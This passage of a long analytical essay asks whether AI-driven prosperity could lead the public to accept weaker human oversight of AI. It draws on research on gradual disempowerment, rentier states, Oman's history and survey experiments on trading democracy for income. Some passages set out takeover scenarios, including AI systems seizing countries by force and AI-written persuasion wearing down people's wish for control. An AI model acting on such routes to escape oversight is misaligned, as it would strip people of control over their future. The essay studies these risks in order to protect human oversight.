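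Krueger also doubts that leaders' self-interest would protect anyone. A leader might gladly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards, and each leader who did so would put pressure on the rest. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

### An adviser for everyone

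The sceptics' case relies heavily on people having AI that works for them. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, envisages AI agents that represent people faithfully, learn what they want, and cheaply negotiate and check agreements for them. Such an agent could read the 900-page contract that no household has time for.

In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit thinks these agents would help somewhat, but that companies and states would have better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and a clever person can sometimes outwit them. If both sides use AI, the company can buy far more computing power. Its agents can also share information and follow one strategy, while its customers' agents all have different instructions. He concludes that people would also need something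 like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. One commenter proposes that the government give each citizen an equally capable agent and let the agents debate under fixed rules, as a parliament.

Duvenaud is less sure of the outcome. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he says the crux for him is whether problems that require cooperation get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that humans had missed. They might also race to make threats they can't take back, or the weaker ones might refuse a complicated deal because they fear a trap.

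Good advice from AI doesn't help people who ignore it, and political leaders already often choose bad advisers. A comment on Davidson's post suggests that AI advisers might be more likely to give enough warning of a disaster that would kill everyone than of relative disempowerment. This seriously weakens the sceptics' case, because abundance could buy public tolerance only under relative disempowerment.

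### How kings lost their power

Kulveit illustrates formal power without real power with the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these duties and could use the money. Today's king has almost no say, though the agency still collects tax in his name. British monarchs can still refuse assent to a law, but none has since 1708.

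Another commenter on Davidson's post replies that kings lost their power by force. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was deposed in favor of a successor who accepted much tighter limits. The American colonies fought a war to leave British rule, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Parliament could then ask politely for the powers that remained, because later kings knew what might happen if they refused. The commenter thinks the AI equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force and the others then surrendering, which is much closer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

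If Kulveit's reading is right, oversight of AI could fade while elections and ministries continued, and nobody could name the year when they stopped mattering. The survival of these institutions would then be poor evidence of human control. A better test would be whether an AI system changes when a minister orders a change to it.

If human oversight can be lost only when somebody takes power from the people who hold it, the public would notice and fight back. But Charles I and Louis XVI also noticed and had every reason to resist, and they lost because their opponents had become stronger. A public that notices only after the economy has stopped needing its labour could also be too weak to win.

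British history fits both readings at different times. Open conflict in the seventeenth century established that Parliament would win a confrontation, and the crown then lost its remaining powers with much less fighting. If AI followed this pattern, the event to watch for would be a public dispute in which a government tried to stop an important system and had to back down. Later retreats might attract little attention. The comparison is loose, however, because Parliament wanted the king's power and organised to get it, while AI systems might end up with control that nobody had tried to give them.

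According to a further comment, aristocrats gave up power partly because they were persuaded to. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats who read them became sincerely convinced that they should give up power. If AI writes most of what people read, it might persuade them to stop wanting control in the same way. The commenter is still fairly hopeful, because AI could write wittily for every side, while the French court put up with Voltaire because it had nobody as witty on its own side. Even if only 1 per cent of AI-written material defended human control, that material might be about as engaging as the rest.

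### What has to be true

For the public to notice and correct course, at least these claims about the world need to hold:

1. **People who are well off still care enough about oversight to act.** Polls find a good deal of unease about AI, but a worried answer costs nothing.
2. **They find out in time.** Failures have to come early, and people have to trace them to missing oversight.
3. **Formal power still works.** Votes, court orders and ownership must change what AI systems do, even when the systems are too complex for officials to follow.
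4. **Good checks are cheap.** If oversight costs most of the benefits, voters face the choice that the sceptics say they can avoid.
5. **People have honest AI advisers and listen to them.** These advisers must also hold their own against the ones that companies and states can afford.
6. **Competitors can agree on limits.** The people who run AI companies and governments must also be willing to share control with the public, or unable to refuse. Their wish to keep their own power doesn't guarantee this.
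7. **People can rebuild oversight after losing it.** Voters have sometimes reversed democratic backsliding, as in Hungary, but the new government there took over ministries that people still knew how to run.

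## Two other views: that no purchase is needed, and that the trade could be a good one

The public's contentment matters only if the public can still affect what happens. If governments and companies stop needing people's work, taxes and spending, they may have no reason to keep anyone happy, and AI abundance would never reach most households. People might also be right to hand over some of their control, in which case their tolerance would come from good judgment rather than being bought.

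### Why rulers might stop paying

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers, workers and customers, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that taxes wages earns more when its citizens are healthy and educated, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Companies that compete for scarce staff offer high salaries, and some in Silicon Valley also do their employees' laundry.

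AI could remove the state's financial reason to fund schooling, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $15,000 and raises a person's pay by $4,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state collects an extra $1,200 a year, or $48,000 in total, ignoring interest. If competition from AI cuts the gain in pay to $1,000 a year, the state collects only $12,000, which is less than it spent. So schooling can stop paying for itself long before wages reach zero.

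Drago and Laine expect the change to start inside companies. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. In their scenario, firms stop hiring junior staff, then replace the employees above them. As wages shrink, governments rely more on taxing the companies that own or use AI. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. For comparison, The Intelligence Curse puts oil's share of state revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. It treats a shift towards such figures as the sign that the curse has begun.

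The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and a government with oil still needs people to staff its ministries and army. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools. And a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind rivals that didn't.

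Votes are supposed to protect people who bring in no money. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments still court them, as Orbán did in Hungary with an extra month's pension. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei doubts that votes can do this alone. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would collect much of the new wealth. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that without this leverage a few very rich people could effectively control government policy while elections continued. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of US GDP in his day. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei puts Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion.

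The pensioners are only weak evidence against him, because they live among workers who can strike and who expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet had an electorate where almost nobody works.

### What oil states did with the money

Oil states are the closest available test of whether rulers neglect people whose labour they don't need, and some have been generous. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine's explanation is that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. They cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

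Norway alone is a poor test. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, which the series also discusses, differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Scholars also disagree about how to measure oil's effect on democracy and whether it exists in every period.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares a more closely matched pair, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle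 kept the oil money.

Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from the threats the rulers faced. Oman found oil in the mid-1960s under Sultan Said, who refused to share the proceeds. In 1968 he budgeted 75 per cent for defence, 1.3 per cent for health and 0.8 per cent for education. He believed that schooling led to revolt, and told British diplomats that they had lost India by educating its people. Meanwhile, a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar grew into a movement to overthrow the government, and in 1969 a second group began organising in the rest of the country.

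In July 1970 Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British support. Both Qaboos and the British thought development would prevent a revolution. Government spending more than doubled by 1971. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil income was growing fast enough to pay for both schools and soldiers. By 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

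Oman already had oil under Said, so the oil alone didn't produce the schools. But British advisers had unusually strong influence there, and the quarrel within the ruling family may have affected the new sultan's choices. So Eibl and Hertog also compared countries around the world. In oil states where an organised movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the following 15 years than in oil states without such a threat. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because building clinics won't win over people who want their own country.

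Drago and Laine give three reasons why this research offers little comfort about AI. Rulers who pay under threat still don't want to pay, they can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Eibl and Hertog's account partly answers the worry about a return to repression. Welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. But this protection depends on rulers fearing their opponents, so it too would disappear if drones made revolt hopeless.

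### Paying without listening

Writers on AI often treat two predictions as one: that rulers will stop paying people, and that they will keep paying but stop listening. Norway fits neither prediction, but Equatorial Guinea fits the first, and Oman after 1970 fits the second, because its sultan built schools and hospitals while keeping control of policy.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) show how the confusion arises in *Position*, which proposes taxing the use of AI models. They argue that governments living on AI revenue will lose their reason to respond to citizens, and support this by stating that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about Oman is hard to reconcile with the country's fall in child deaths. Oman would have supported their argument better as an example of a government that pays its people and doesn't need to consult them.

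The economist Carvalho (2025) discusses the risk of neglect more carefully in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that rich countries built their welfare states to ward off socialist revolution, and that elites who no longer depended on the masses would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

A government buys tolerance only if it pays people while ignoring their views, and the result is relative disempowerment. Rulers who stop paying give people nothing in exchange for the influence they lose.

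Rulers also have no reason to pay for compliance they can already force. Qaboos paid because the public could still make trouble, and a government that sends out AI dividends to keep people quiet would be doing so for the same reason. The two predictions could therefore both come true, one after the other. People would receive generous payments while they could still vote a government out or bring it down, and might lose them once they couldn't. On this account, contentment would be most dangerous in the early years, when people had the most power to insist on lasting protections.

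Payments also don't reliably keep people quiet. Moritz (2018), in *Reformers and the Rentier State*, drew on 135 interviews with citizens of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, and found that even some people whom the state's wealth should have pacified challenged it. Ideology was one of the forces that could outweigh the money. Freer (2017) adds that the standard theory of rentier states can't account for their Islamist movements, because it holds that citizens organise only when someone threatens their share of the income. The amount may matter as well. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can provoke it.

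### When handing over control could be wise

People often give others power over them without losing dignity. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The players have agreed to the coach's power and benefit from it, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Many democracies similarly let an independent central bank set interest rates because they expect it to do better than politicians facing an election.

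People could reason the same way about AI. If a medical system made far fewer fatal mistakes than human doctors, and a committee that could overrule it usually made its decisions worse, some patients would die because of the oversight, and many families would want the committee to stay out of the way. 80,000 Hours, in its summary of Kulveit and colleagues, allows that humanity might one day gladly hand the future to AI systems that it regarded as worthy descendants. It warns about a handover that nobody intended and few people would endorse.

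The coach's authority rests on conditions that a handover to AI would also have to meet:

- **People know what they are giving up.** The players know what a coach does. A public would need to know how well the systems perform, who profits from them, and how uncertain the risk of a rare disaster is.
- **They can take it back.** Players can leave a team, and a parliament can change the law that governs its central bank. Whether people could do the same with AI in practice is a separate and difficult matter.
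- **They are not choosing under pressure.** A player whose family will go hungry unless he obeys the coach hasn't freely accepted the coach's authority.

The condition about pressure is harder to meet than it looks. In the earlier example of the town, nobody threatens anyone, yet every household signs up for an arrangement that all of them would vote against. A country that loosens its controls because a rival has done so is in a similar position. To be free, the choice would probably have to be made collectively, by people who could safely refuse.

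Permanent handovers raise a further difficulty. We usually let adults make irrevocable choices for themselves, but a generation that gave up control for good would also be choosing for its grandchildren, who couldn't have agreed to it.

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that being treated well isn't enough to make someone free. On his account, which he calls republican after a much older political tradition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that the people affected have no control over the interference. This is true even if it never interferes. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

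Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to AI that is much more intelligent than people and wishes them well. Pettit holds that citizens under a government's power can remain free if they can effectively contest its decisions. Sparrow argues that their final safeguard is the ability to overthrow the government, and that a superintelligent system could defeat any such attempt. People would therefore be free only as long as the system chose to leave them alone. He thinks a promise that it would never want to harm them doesn't change this, because it still could. He expects people to respond by trying to please the system, much as a dog tries to please its owner. He thinks we should consider stopping any research that might lead to such a system.

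Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this argument would also apply to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could interfere in human lives without human control. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that no such God exists, and many people would find that conclusion hard to accept.

Luck then imagines a future in which technology has made people rich and decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. A friendly AI system that can never act against human interests has to let them, while one that can act against those interests stops them. Luck thinks the outcome with the second system is clearly better, even though that system dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us for the right reasons. Parents have this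 kind of power over their children, and few people want to abolish it.

This shows that domination can be worth accepting to protect others from us, but it is weaker support for accepting domination in return for our own comfort, which is the trade at issue here. Parents also expect their children to grow up and take charge of their own lives. Luck concedes that the comparison with children is imperfect, since adults are less vulnerable, and isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

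Bales's example of the coach suggests a more direct reply, that power held with people's continuing consent needn't be domination. Pettit's objection then applies only to arrangements that people can't effectively challenge or end. If parliament can switch off the tax agency's system and run the agency without it, the household can accept the system's assessments and remain free in Pettit's sense. If switching it off would cut off services that millions of people need, parliament's power is mostly formal, however good the service is. An arrangement with Sparrow's superintelligence would fail this test unless people had some way to restrain it, which he doesn't expect them to have.

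### Learning to like it

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which are desires people adjust to fit what they can get. People who have lived for years under systems they can't challenge might stop wanting to challenge them, and might sincerely say so. The arrangement would then have produced the consent that was supposed to justify it.

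AI could also shape people's wishes directly. Bales notes that one way to exercise power over people is to influence what they want and believe to suit you. Amodei worries about people being "puppeted" by AI systems that watch everything they do and tell them what to do and say. Such people might have a good life by most measures but no freedom or pride in what they had achieved. Many might still tell a pollster that they were satisfied.

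Defenders of delegation can answer that all preferences develop within some set of options. Few people today want to grind their own flour, but nobody takes this as evidence that supermarkets have oppressed them. It is also risky to dismiss what people say they want on the grounds that their circumstances have warped it. Pettit himself counts it as domination when someone overrides your view of your interests with their own, even if they mean well.

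It may still be possible to tell adapting from learning. Someone who prefers an AI-run tax office after using both it and a human-run one has learned something, while someone who stopped thinking about the human office because it closed years ago may only have adapted. Bringing the human office back would help to show which it was, since people who had only adapted would presumably want it again. This means keeping a decent human-run alternative open somewhere for people to try, because a neglected office with untrained staff would make the AI look better than it is.

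### Comfort without a say in the future

Another objection applies even if people live well and want nothing else. Bales distinguishes two kinds of disempowerment besides domination. People may lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, or humanity may lose its influence over how civilisation develops. A family with a comfortable home, good medicine and close friends could still be fully capable of building a good life after humanity had lost all of that influence.

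That loss could be enormous without affecting living standards for a long time. In 80,000 Hours' account of the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems with no conscious experience might gradually replace people, or ruthless competition between digital agents might come to dominate. Either could leave the future with little of value. The Intelligence Curse argues more mildly that even if people without power stayed comfortable, they might miss much greater and more fulfilling futures. It also argues that the comfort probably wouldn't last, because neither greed nor competition stops by itself once everyone is rich.

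One reply is that people can live well without steering civilisation or even being useful to it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ranks meaning, purpose and agency above income, but is optimistic that people could lead deeply purposeful lives even if AI were better than them at everything. He is talking mainly about work and achievement, though, and a person can be proud of a novel or a garden without having any say in how the country is run. Defenders of the trade could also point out that human control has an alarming record, including two world wars, and that a wiser AI might waste less of the future than we would.

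That argument holds only if the AI is wiser about what is worth having, as well as more competent at getting it, and people would have to judge this with the limited understanding they have now. If they were wrong, they might lose only a few decades if they could change course later, but otherwise they would lose whatever better futures they had failed to imagine.

### Telling a decision from a bought silence

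A public that has thought about AI and accepted less control can look the same from outside as one that keeps quiet because the money is good. Suppose two countries both let an AI system assess everyone's taxes, and both send each household $2,000 a month from taxes on AI companies. In each country, 80 per cent of people tell pollsters they are content. People in the first approve of the system because it is accurate and fair, while people in the second mainly fear that complaining about it would put the payment at risk.

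A change in the payment alone would help tell them apart. If the payment fell to $1,500 for some unrelated reason while the tax system worked as before, support for the system should hold up fairly well in the first country and drop sharply in the second. This evidence would be imperfect, because people who are angry about money often blame things that didn't cause the problem. A fall in support after the system began making mistakes would be much weaker evidence, since people who had delegated thoughtfully would also change their minds.

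Support for the system is also better evidence of what people think if they can vote and organise against it and still receive the full payment. The history of the change helps show whether a country chose it. The country probably didn't if it can't say when it decided, and probably did if it debated the change while its human tax office still worked, voted on it, and has since overruled the system at least once with lasting effect.

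Little can be learned from Oman, where these signs are missing. Many Omanis had good reason to welcome the schools and clinics that Qaboos built, and a British dispatch of 1970 already reported rebels in Dhofar returning to his side. But he was also building a large and efficient army, and nobody had asked the public whether it wanted a say in government as well.

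## Whether prosperity makes people tolerate weaker democracy

Omanis were never asked whether they would give up a say in government for schools and clinics, but researchers have asked survey respondents in about twenty other countries about similar trade-offs. Most of these studies are conjoint experiments, in which respondents evaluate invented politicians or countries. The answers depend heavily on what people would be giving up and on how prosperity affects their support.

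A boom could add enough support for a government to outweigh the votes it loses by attacking the courts. It could also make voters mind the attack less. Suppose a president presides over a weak or a strong economy, and either respects the courts or attacks them. These invented figures show the share of voters who support the president in each case:

| | Respects the courts | Attacks the courts | Penalty for the attack |
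|---|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Strong economy, if it only adds support | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Strong economy, if it also shrinks the penalty | 70% | 67% | 3 points |

A strong economy lets the president attack the courts and keep a majority, whether prosperity simply adds support or shrinks the penalty for the attack. If it only adds support, the attack still loses the president 15 points, and an opponent who credibly promised the same economy with independent courts could win those voters over. If it shrinks the penalty, the opponent has only 3 points to gain, because most voters have stopped caring about the courts. Orbán's defeat after living standards fell fits both accounts, since under either one a president who has attacked the courts drops to 35 per cent when the economy weakens.

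The same distinction applies to AI. If abundance only adds support, people will still want human oversight back whenever they can have it without losing the services. If abundance instead shrinks the penalty for lost oversight, people will have become indifferent to the loss, much as Tocqueville feared.

### Competent candidates who break the rules

Frederiksen (2022), in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, tested the distinction directly, using competence instead of prosperity. More than 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea each rated the appeal of every candidate in ten invented pairs from 1 to 5, producing more than 260,000 ratings. The candidates had one of five levels of competence, and some had violated democratic rules or norms. They also varied in age, profession, party and policies.

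Candidates lost support for undemocratic behaviour and gained it for competence, but the two effects did not interact. The most competent candidates were rated roughly half a point higher than the least competent, whether or not they respected democracy. Voters therefore punished competent rule-breakers about as much as incompetent ones. Yet in all five countries they preferred a competent candidate who broke democratic rules to an incompetent one who kept them. This is the pattern in the table's middle row, where good performance outweighs the penalty without reducing it.

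The finding has held up well. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023), in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, reproduced the main results from the processed data, though they did not have the raw data. The results also held when they dropped the fastest and slowest respondents, and when they used only each person's first two pairs. They estimated that, as competence rose, the share of respondents "very unlikely" to support a candidate fell from about 26 to 16 per cent for democratic candidates and from about 30 to 20 per cent for undemocratic ones. The penalty for being undemocratic was therefore about 4 points at both the lowest and highest levels of competence.

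A penalty of 4 points is also small compared with the 10 points that competence was worth. A leader who performs well can withstand several penalties of that size, even if voters object to every violation. But the violations in the experiment were incremental, and a competent candidate offers only the prospect of good government. Voters might react differently to prosperity they already have.

### Comfort or hardship

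For *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, Mortenson and Nisbet (2025) showed 623 Americans from an online panel five pairs of invented countries in August 2024 and asked them to pick the one in each pair that was closer to their ideal democracy. Each profile described the country's economic well-being, rule of law, political equality and freedom of expression. Each feature could treat everyone well, favour people like the respondent, or put them at a disadvantage. For the economy, this meant that everyone could meet their needs, that people like the respondent were wealthy, or that people like the respondent were poor.

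When everyone in a country could meet their needs, respondents chose it more than half the time, even if its courts were biased against people like them. When people like them were poor, respondents chose the country less than 55 per cent of the time, even if the law treated everyone equally. The results were similar for political equality and freedom of expression.

Mortenson and Nisbet conclude that hardship weakens people's commitment to democratic principles, as does Northwestern University's summary for the public, *Pocketbook realities reshape Americans’ commitment to democratic ideals*. But the figures can equally support the reading that comfort weakens this commitment, since broad prosperity made a country with biased courts acceptable. Abundance from AI would make people more protective of human oversight under the first reading and less protective under the second.

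The percentages may not show either. The invented table above fits both of them, although in its first two rows attacking the courts lowers support by 15 points whether the economy is weak or strong. The strong economy there only adds support, putting both figures above 50 per cent, while both are below 55 with a weak economy. Respondents who disliked poverty and biased courts separately would produce this result without becoming any less principled.

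Mortenson and Nisbet do report statistical tests in which the effect of each democratic feature varied with the state of the economy, so the two probably weren't completely separate. But they acknowledge that they can't show statistically which moderates the other. They favour the economy as the moderator, partly because economic conditions change more often than a country's laws do. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for a shrinking penalty is still thin, especially compared with the evidence from Frederiksen's much larger sample.

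They also use their results to explain why warnings about democracy failed to defeat Donald Trump in 2024. Yet in the NBC exit poll they cite, Trump won 52 per cent of the voters who thought democracy was under threat. Many of those voters evidently cared about democracy but disagreed about who was threatening it, and that disagreement has little to do with the price of food.

After the experiment, respondents ranked nine features by how essential each was to democracy, but these rankings were only weakly related to which countries they had chosen. Age and education explained more of the differences between people. If the same is true of AI, a poll in which most people call human oversight essential is weak evidence of what they would accept in exchange for it.

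### The price of an election

Courts may matter less to people than elections, which Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) studied in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*. In late 2021 and early 2022, they showed seven pairs of invented societies to 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. The societies differed in whether people chose the national government through free elections, the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, whether there was a public health system, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead.

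Free elections raised the chance that someone would choose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France, and by more than 50 in the United States. No other feature mattered as much. Adserà and colleagues then convert this preference into money:

price of elections = effect of free elections ÷ effect of one extra average income.

Adserà and colleagues calculate from people's ratings of societies that elections are worth an extra 168 per cent of average income in Brazil, 219 per cent in the United States and 236 per cent in France. Someone on an average income would therefore have to earn roughly three times as much before preferring a society without elections. The calculation compares the effects of elections and income on people's choices. If elections made a society 40 percentage points more likely to be chosen and an extra average income made it 20 points more likely, elections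 would be worth two average incomes.

The experiment offered incomes of only 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so nobody in it turned down a tripled income. The tripled-income figure comes from extending a straight line far beyond that range, which assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the one before.

Adserà and colleagues also estimate that about 75 per cent of respondents preferred a society with elections to an otherwise identical one without them. In their simulations, a majority gave up elections only after everyone's income had risen by about 400 per cent in Brazil and France and 500 per cent in the United States. These figures rely on the same straight-line assumption, so they are better evidence that the preference is strong than of how much income it would take to overcome it. About a fifth of respondents leaned against democracy, most of them weakly.

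Health care was a more effective inducement than money in France. French respondents valued a public health system at about 200 per cent of average income, nearly as much as elections. A slight majority of them preferred a society without elections to one with elections when the first provided public health care and rewarded effort and the second did neither. Most Brazilian and American respondents still chose the society with elections.

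This result may apply better to an AI medical system that has been running for twenty years than to one that is just starting. French people already have public health insurance, so they may have been defending something they would hate to lose. A new service that people have never relied on might not tempt them as much. Cheap medical advice is already among AI's most popular benefits, but it may be too new to make people accept weaker democracy when a monthly payment couldn't.

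### What happens to the price as people get richer

In the spring of 2025, the same researchers repeated the exercise in eight countries, surveying about 2,000 people in most of them and fewer in Argentina and Singapore (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*). This time a respondent's income could range from about a third of the national average to almost three times it, so estimating the prices took less guesswork. The effects below are increases in the chance that someone chooses a society. The prices are medians, given as a share of average monthly income.

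| Country | Effect of free elections | Price of free elections |
|---|---|---|
| China (urban) | 9 points | 27% |
| Singapore | 15 points | 41% |
| India (urban) | 10 points | 46% |
| Philippines | 19 points | 67% |
| South Africa | about 25 points | 80% |
| Mexico | about 25 points | 90% |
| United States | about 25 points | 119% |
| Argentina | 49 points | 170% |

The ranking of the countries is more reliable than any single price estimate. For Americans alone, the paper's estimates range from about one to about three times average monthly income. Respondents in China may also have had reason to be careful about expressing enthusiasm for elections, even in a survey designed to make their opinions less obvious.

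The most important result for AI is that people who imagined being well off did not care less about elections. Elections made a society more attractive by about the same amount whether it offered the respondent an income above or below the average. As in Frederiksen's experiments, people weighed material benefits against democracy without becoming indifferent to it.

The amount of money people wanted in exchange for elections still rose with income. Respondents with below-average incomes in the invented societies would typically give up elections for extra income worth 20 to 50 per cent of the national average, while those with above-average incomes wanted 50 to 100 per cent. This is because money matters less to people who have more of it. Suppose a poor person and a rich person both value elections at 20 points, but an extra $1,000 a month is worth 10 points to the poor person and only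 4 to the rich one. The poor person would give up elections for $2,000 a month and the rich one for $5,000.

This finding also helps correct the earlier estimate. In the newer study, raising someone's income from 2 to 2.5 times the average hardly improved a society's rating, so for many people with average incomes, even tripling their income might not have been enough.

Adserà and colleagues suggest that the higher price richer people put on giving up democracy could help explain why democracies break down less often in rich countries. If so, AI abundance that reached most households would raise the price of each further concession. A government that had already doubled people's incomes would need to offer them much more to accept the next loss of oversight.

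The danger would come from the early gains, because they would reach people while an extra $500 a month still made a large difference. These gains would also tend to increase tolerance for lost oversight most among the poor. By the time everyone was rich enough to be hard to tempt, they might already have given up all human oversight.

Respondents who thought their compatriots weren't ready for democracy valued elections less than others in the same country did. Similarly, people with a low opinion of human regulators might ask for little in return for giving them up, as Acemoglu and colleagues' model would predict.

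### Checks sell for less than elections

Human oversight of AI is more like a court, an audit office or a regulator than an election. Several experiments suggest that people give up institutions of this kind more readily than they give up elections.

Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, ran the same experiment in six countries, including Egypt, India, Japan and the United States. Respondents chose between invented countries that differed in ten ways. Three concerned democracy: how the country selected its leaders, whether it protected civil liberties, and whether institutions could check the government. The others included national wealth, the respondent's own wealth, health care, corruption and public safety.

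Most respondents chose a country with free and fair elections even if it was poorer or more corrupt. But they generally preferred a very safe country without democratic elections to a very dangerous one with them. They were less attached to civil liberties and institutional checks, and would trade these for social and economic benefits as well as for safety. Chu and colleagues found only small differences between the six countries, which is hard to reconcile with the wide gap between Argentina and China in the previous table. The two studies used different countries and sets of features, so the gap may partly reflect how researchers describe the alternatives.

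Bordeleau (2025), in *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices*, found a similar ranking in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. In the experiment, people weighed five dimensions of democracy against a stronger economy and less crime. They were reluctant to compromise on elections and political rights, but more open to giving up the mechanisms that hold governments accountable. People may find it easier to imagine life without an auditor than without a vote. Unfamiliarity with such institutions is an unlikely explanation, since all three countries are long-established democracies with respected courts and auditors.

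People also put a high monetary value on public safety. In the eight-country study, moving from a neighbourhood where people were frequently afraid to walk alone at night to one where they rarely were was worth about 95 per cent of average monthly income in most countries. That is close to what Mexicans wanted for giving up elections. Kulveit and colleagues' imagined state, in which AI keeps crime low and streets calm, would therefore offer something more persuasive than cheap goods. An AI system that prevented fatal medical errors might have a similar appeal, though none of these experiments included one.

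Tolerance also depends on how much democracy people would lose. Adserà and colleagues note that experiments with candidates usually involve small violations, which many voters forgive, while their own experiment involves having no free elections at all, which few accept. They conclude that leaders in middle-income and rich democracies should find it hard to keep their voters if they violate central democratic norms.

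That conclusion is too optimistic about gradual change. A leader who weakens the courts this year and the election commission the next never has to ask voters to accept a society without elections. Each step is comparable to the violations that voters forgave in the candidate experiments. Households would probably lose oversight of AI in the same way, with a lighter audit one year and less time to appeal the next.

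### Countries that prospered and backslid anyway

Many policymakers believe people turn against democracy when it fails to deliver jobs, wages and services. Samantha Power, then head of the US Agency for International Development, argued in 2023 that supporters of democracy should show that democracies can deliver for their people. If this view is right, AI abundance would remove one of the main causes of backsliding, and governments could protect democracy by spreading the gains widely.

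Carothers and Hartnett examined the economies of twelve backsliding countries in the five years before voters elected the leaders responsible. Inequality was falling in eight, by almost 7 per cent on average, and was roughly stable in the others. Poverty fell in nine. Growth was steady in most, and Bangladesh, India, the Philippines, Poland and Turkey were growing quickly by regional and global standards. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had suffered a major downturn.

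Prosperity evidently doesn't guarantee protection for democracy. But voters in the five fast-growing countries hadn't necessarily grown comfortable and stopped caring about it. According to Carothers and Hartnett, most of the twelve leaders hadn't campaigned on weakening democracy. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan presented his party in Turkey as a democratic alternative and began with some democratic reforms. Law and Justice in Poland kept its more radical ideas out of the 2015 campaign. Only Trump, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines promised specific attacks on democratic institutions, and those promises were parts of much larger platforms.

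Material rewards played a clearer role after the elections. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, whose policies in Mexico favoured the poor, had approval ratings above 60 per cent in his final months in office. Nayib Bukele's ratings in El Salvador sometimes exceeded 90 per cent after he cracked down on crime, and voters re-elected him with almost 85 per cent of the vote. Narendra Modi in India appealed to supporters through nationalism and policies favouring Hindus. Carothers and Hartnett think these leaders stayed popular at least partly by giving supporters what they wanted, only some of which was money. Bukele's popularity fits the survey finding that people will give up a great deal for safety.

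All twelve countries in the study backslid. Without comparable countries that stayed democratic, the study can't show whether prosperity makes backsliding more or less likely. Broader comparisons offer more support for the view that democracies erode when governments fail to deliver for their citizens. Mortenson and Nisbet cite research by Rau and Stokes across many countries, which found that economic inequality is one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion.

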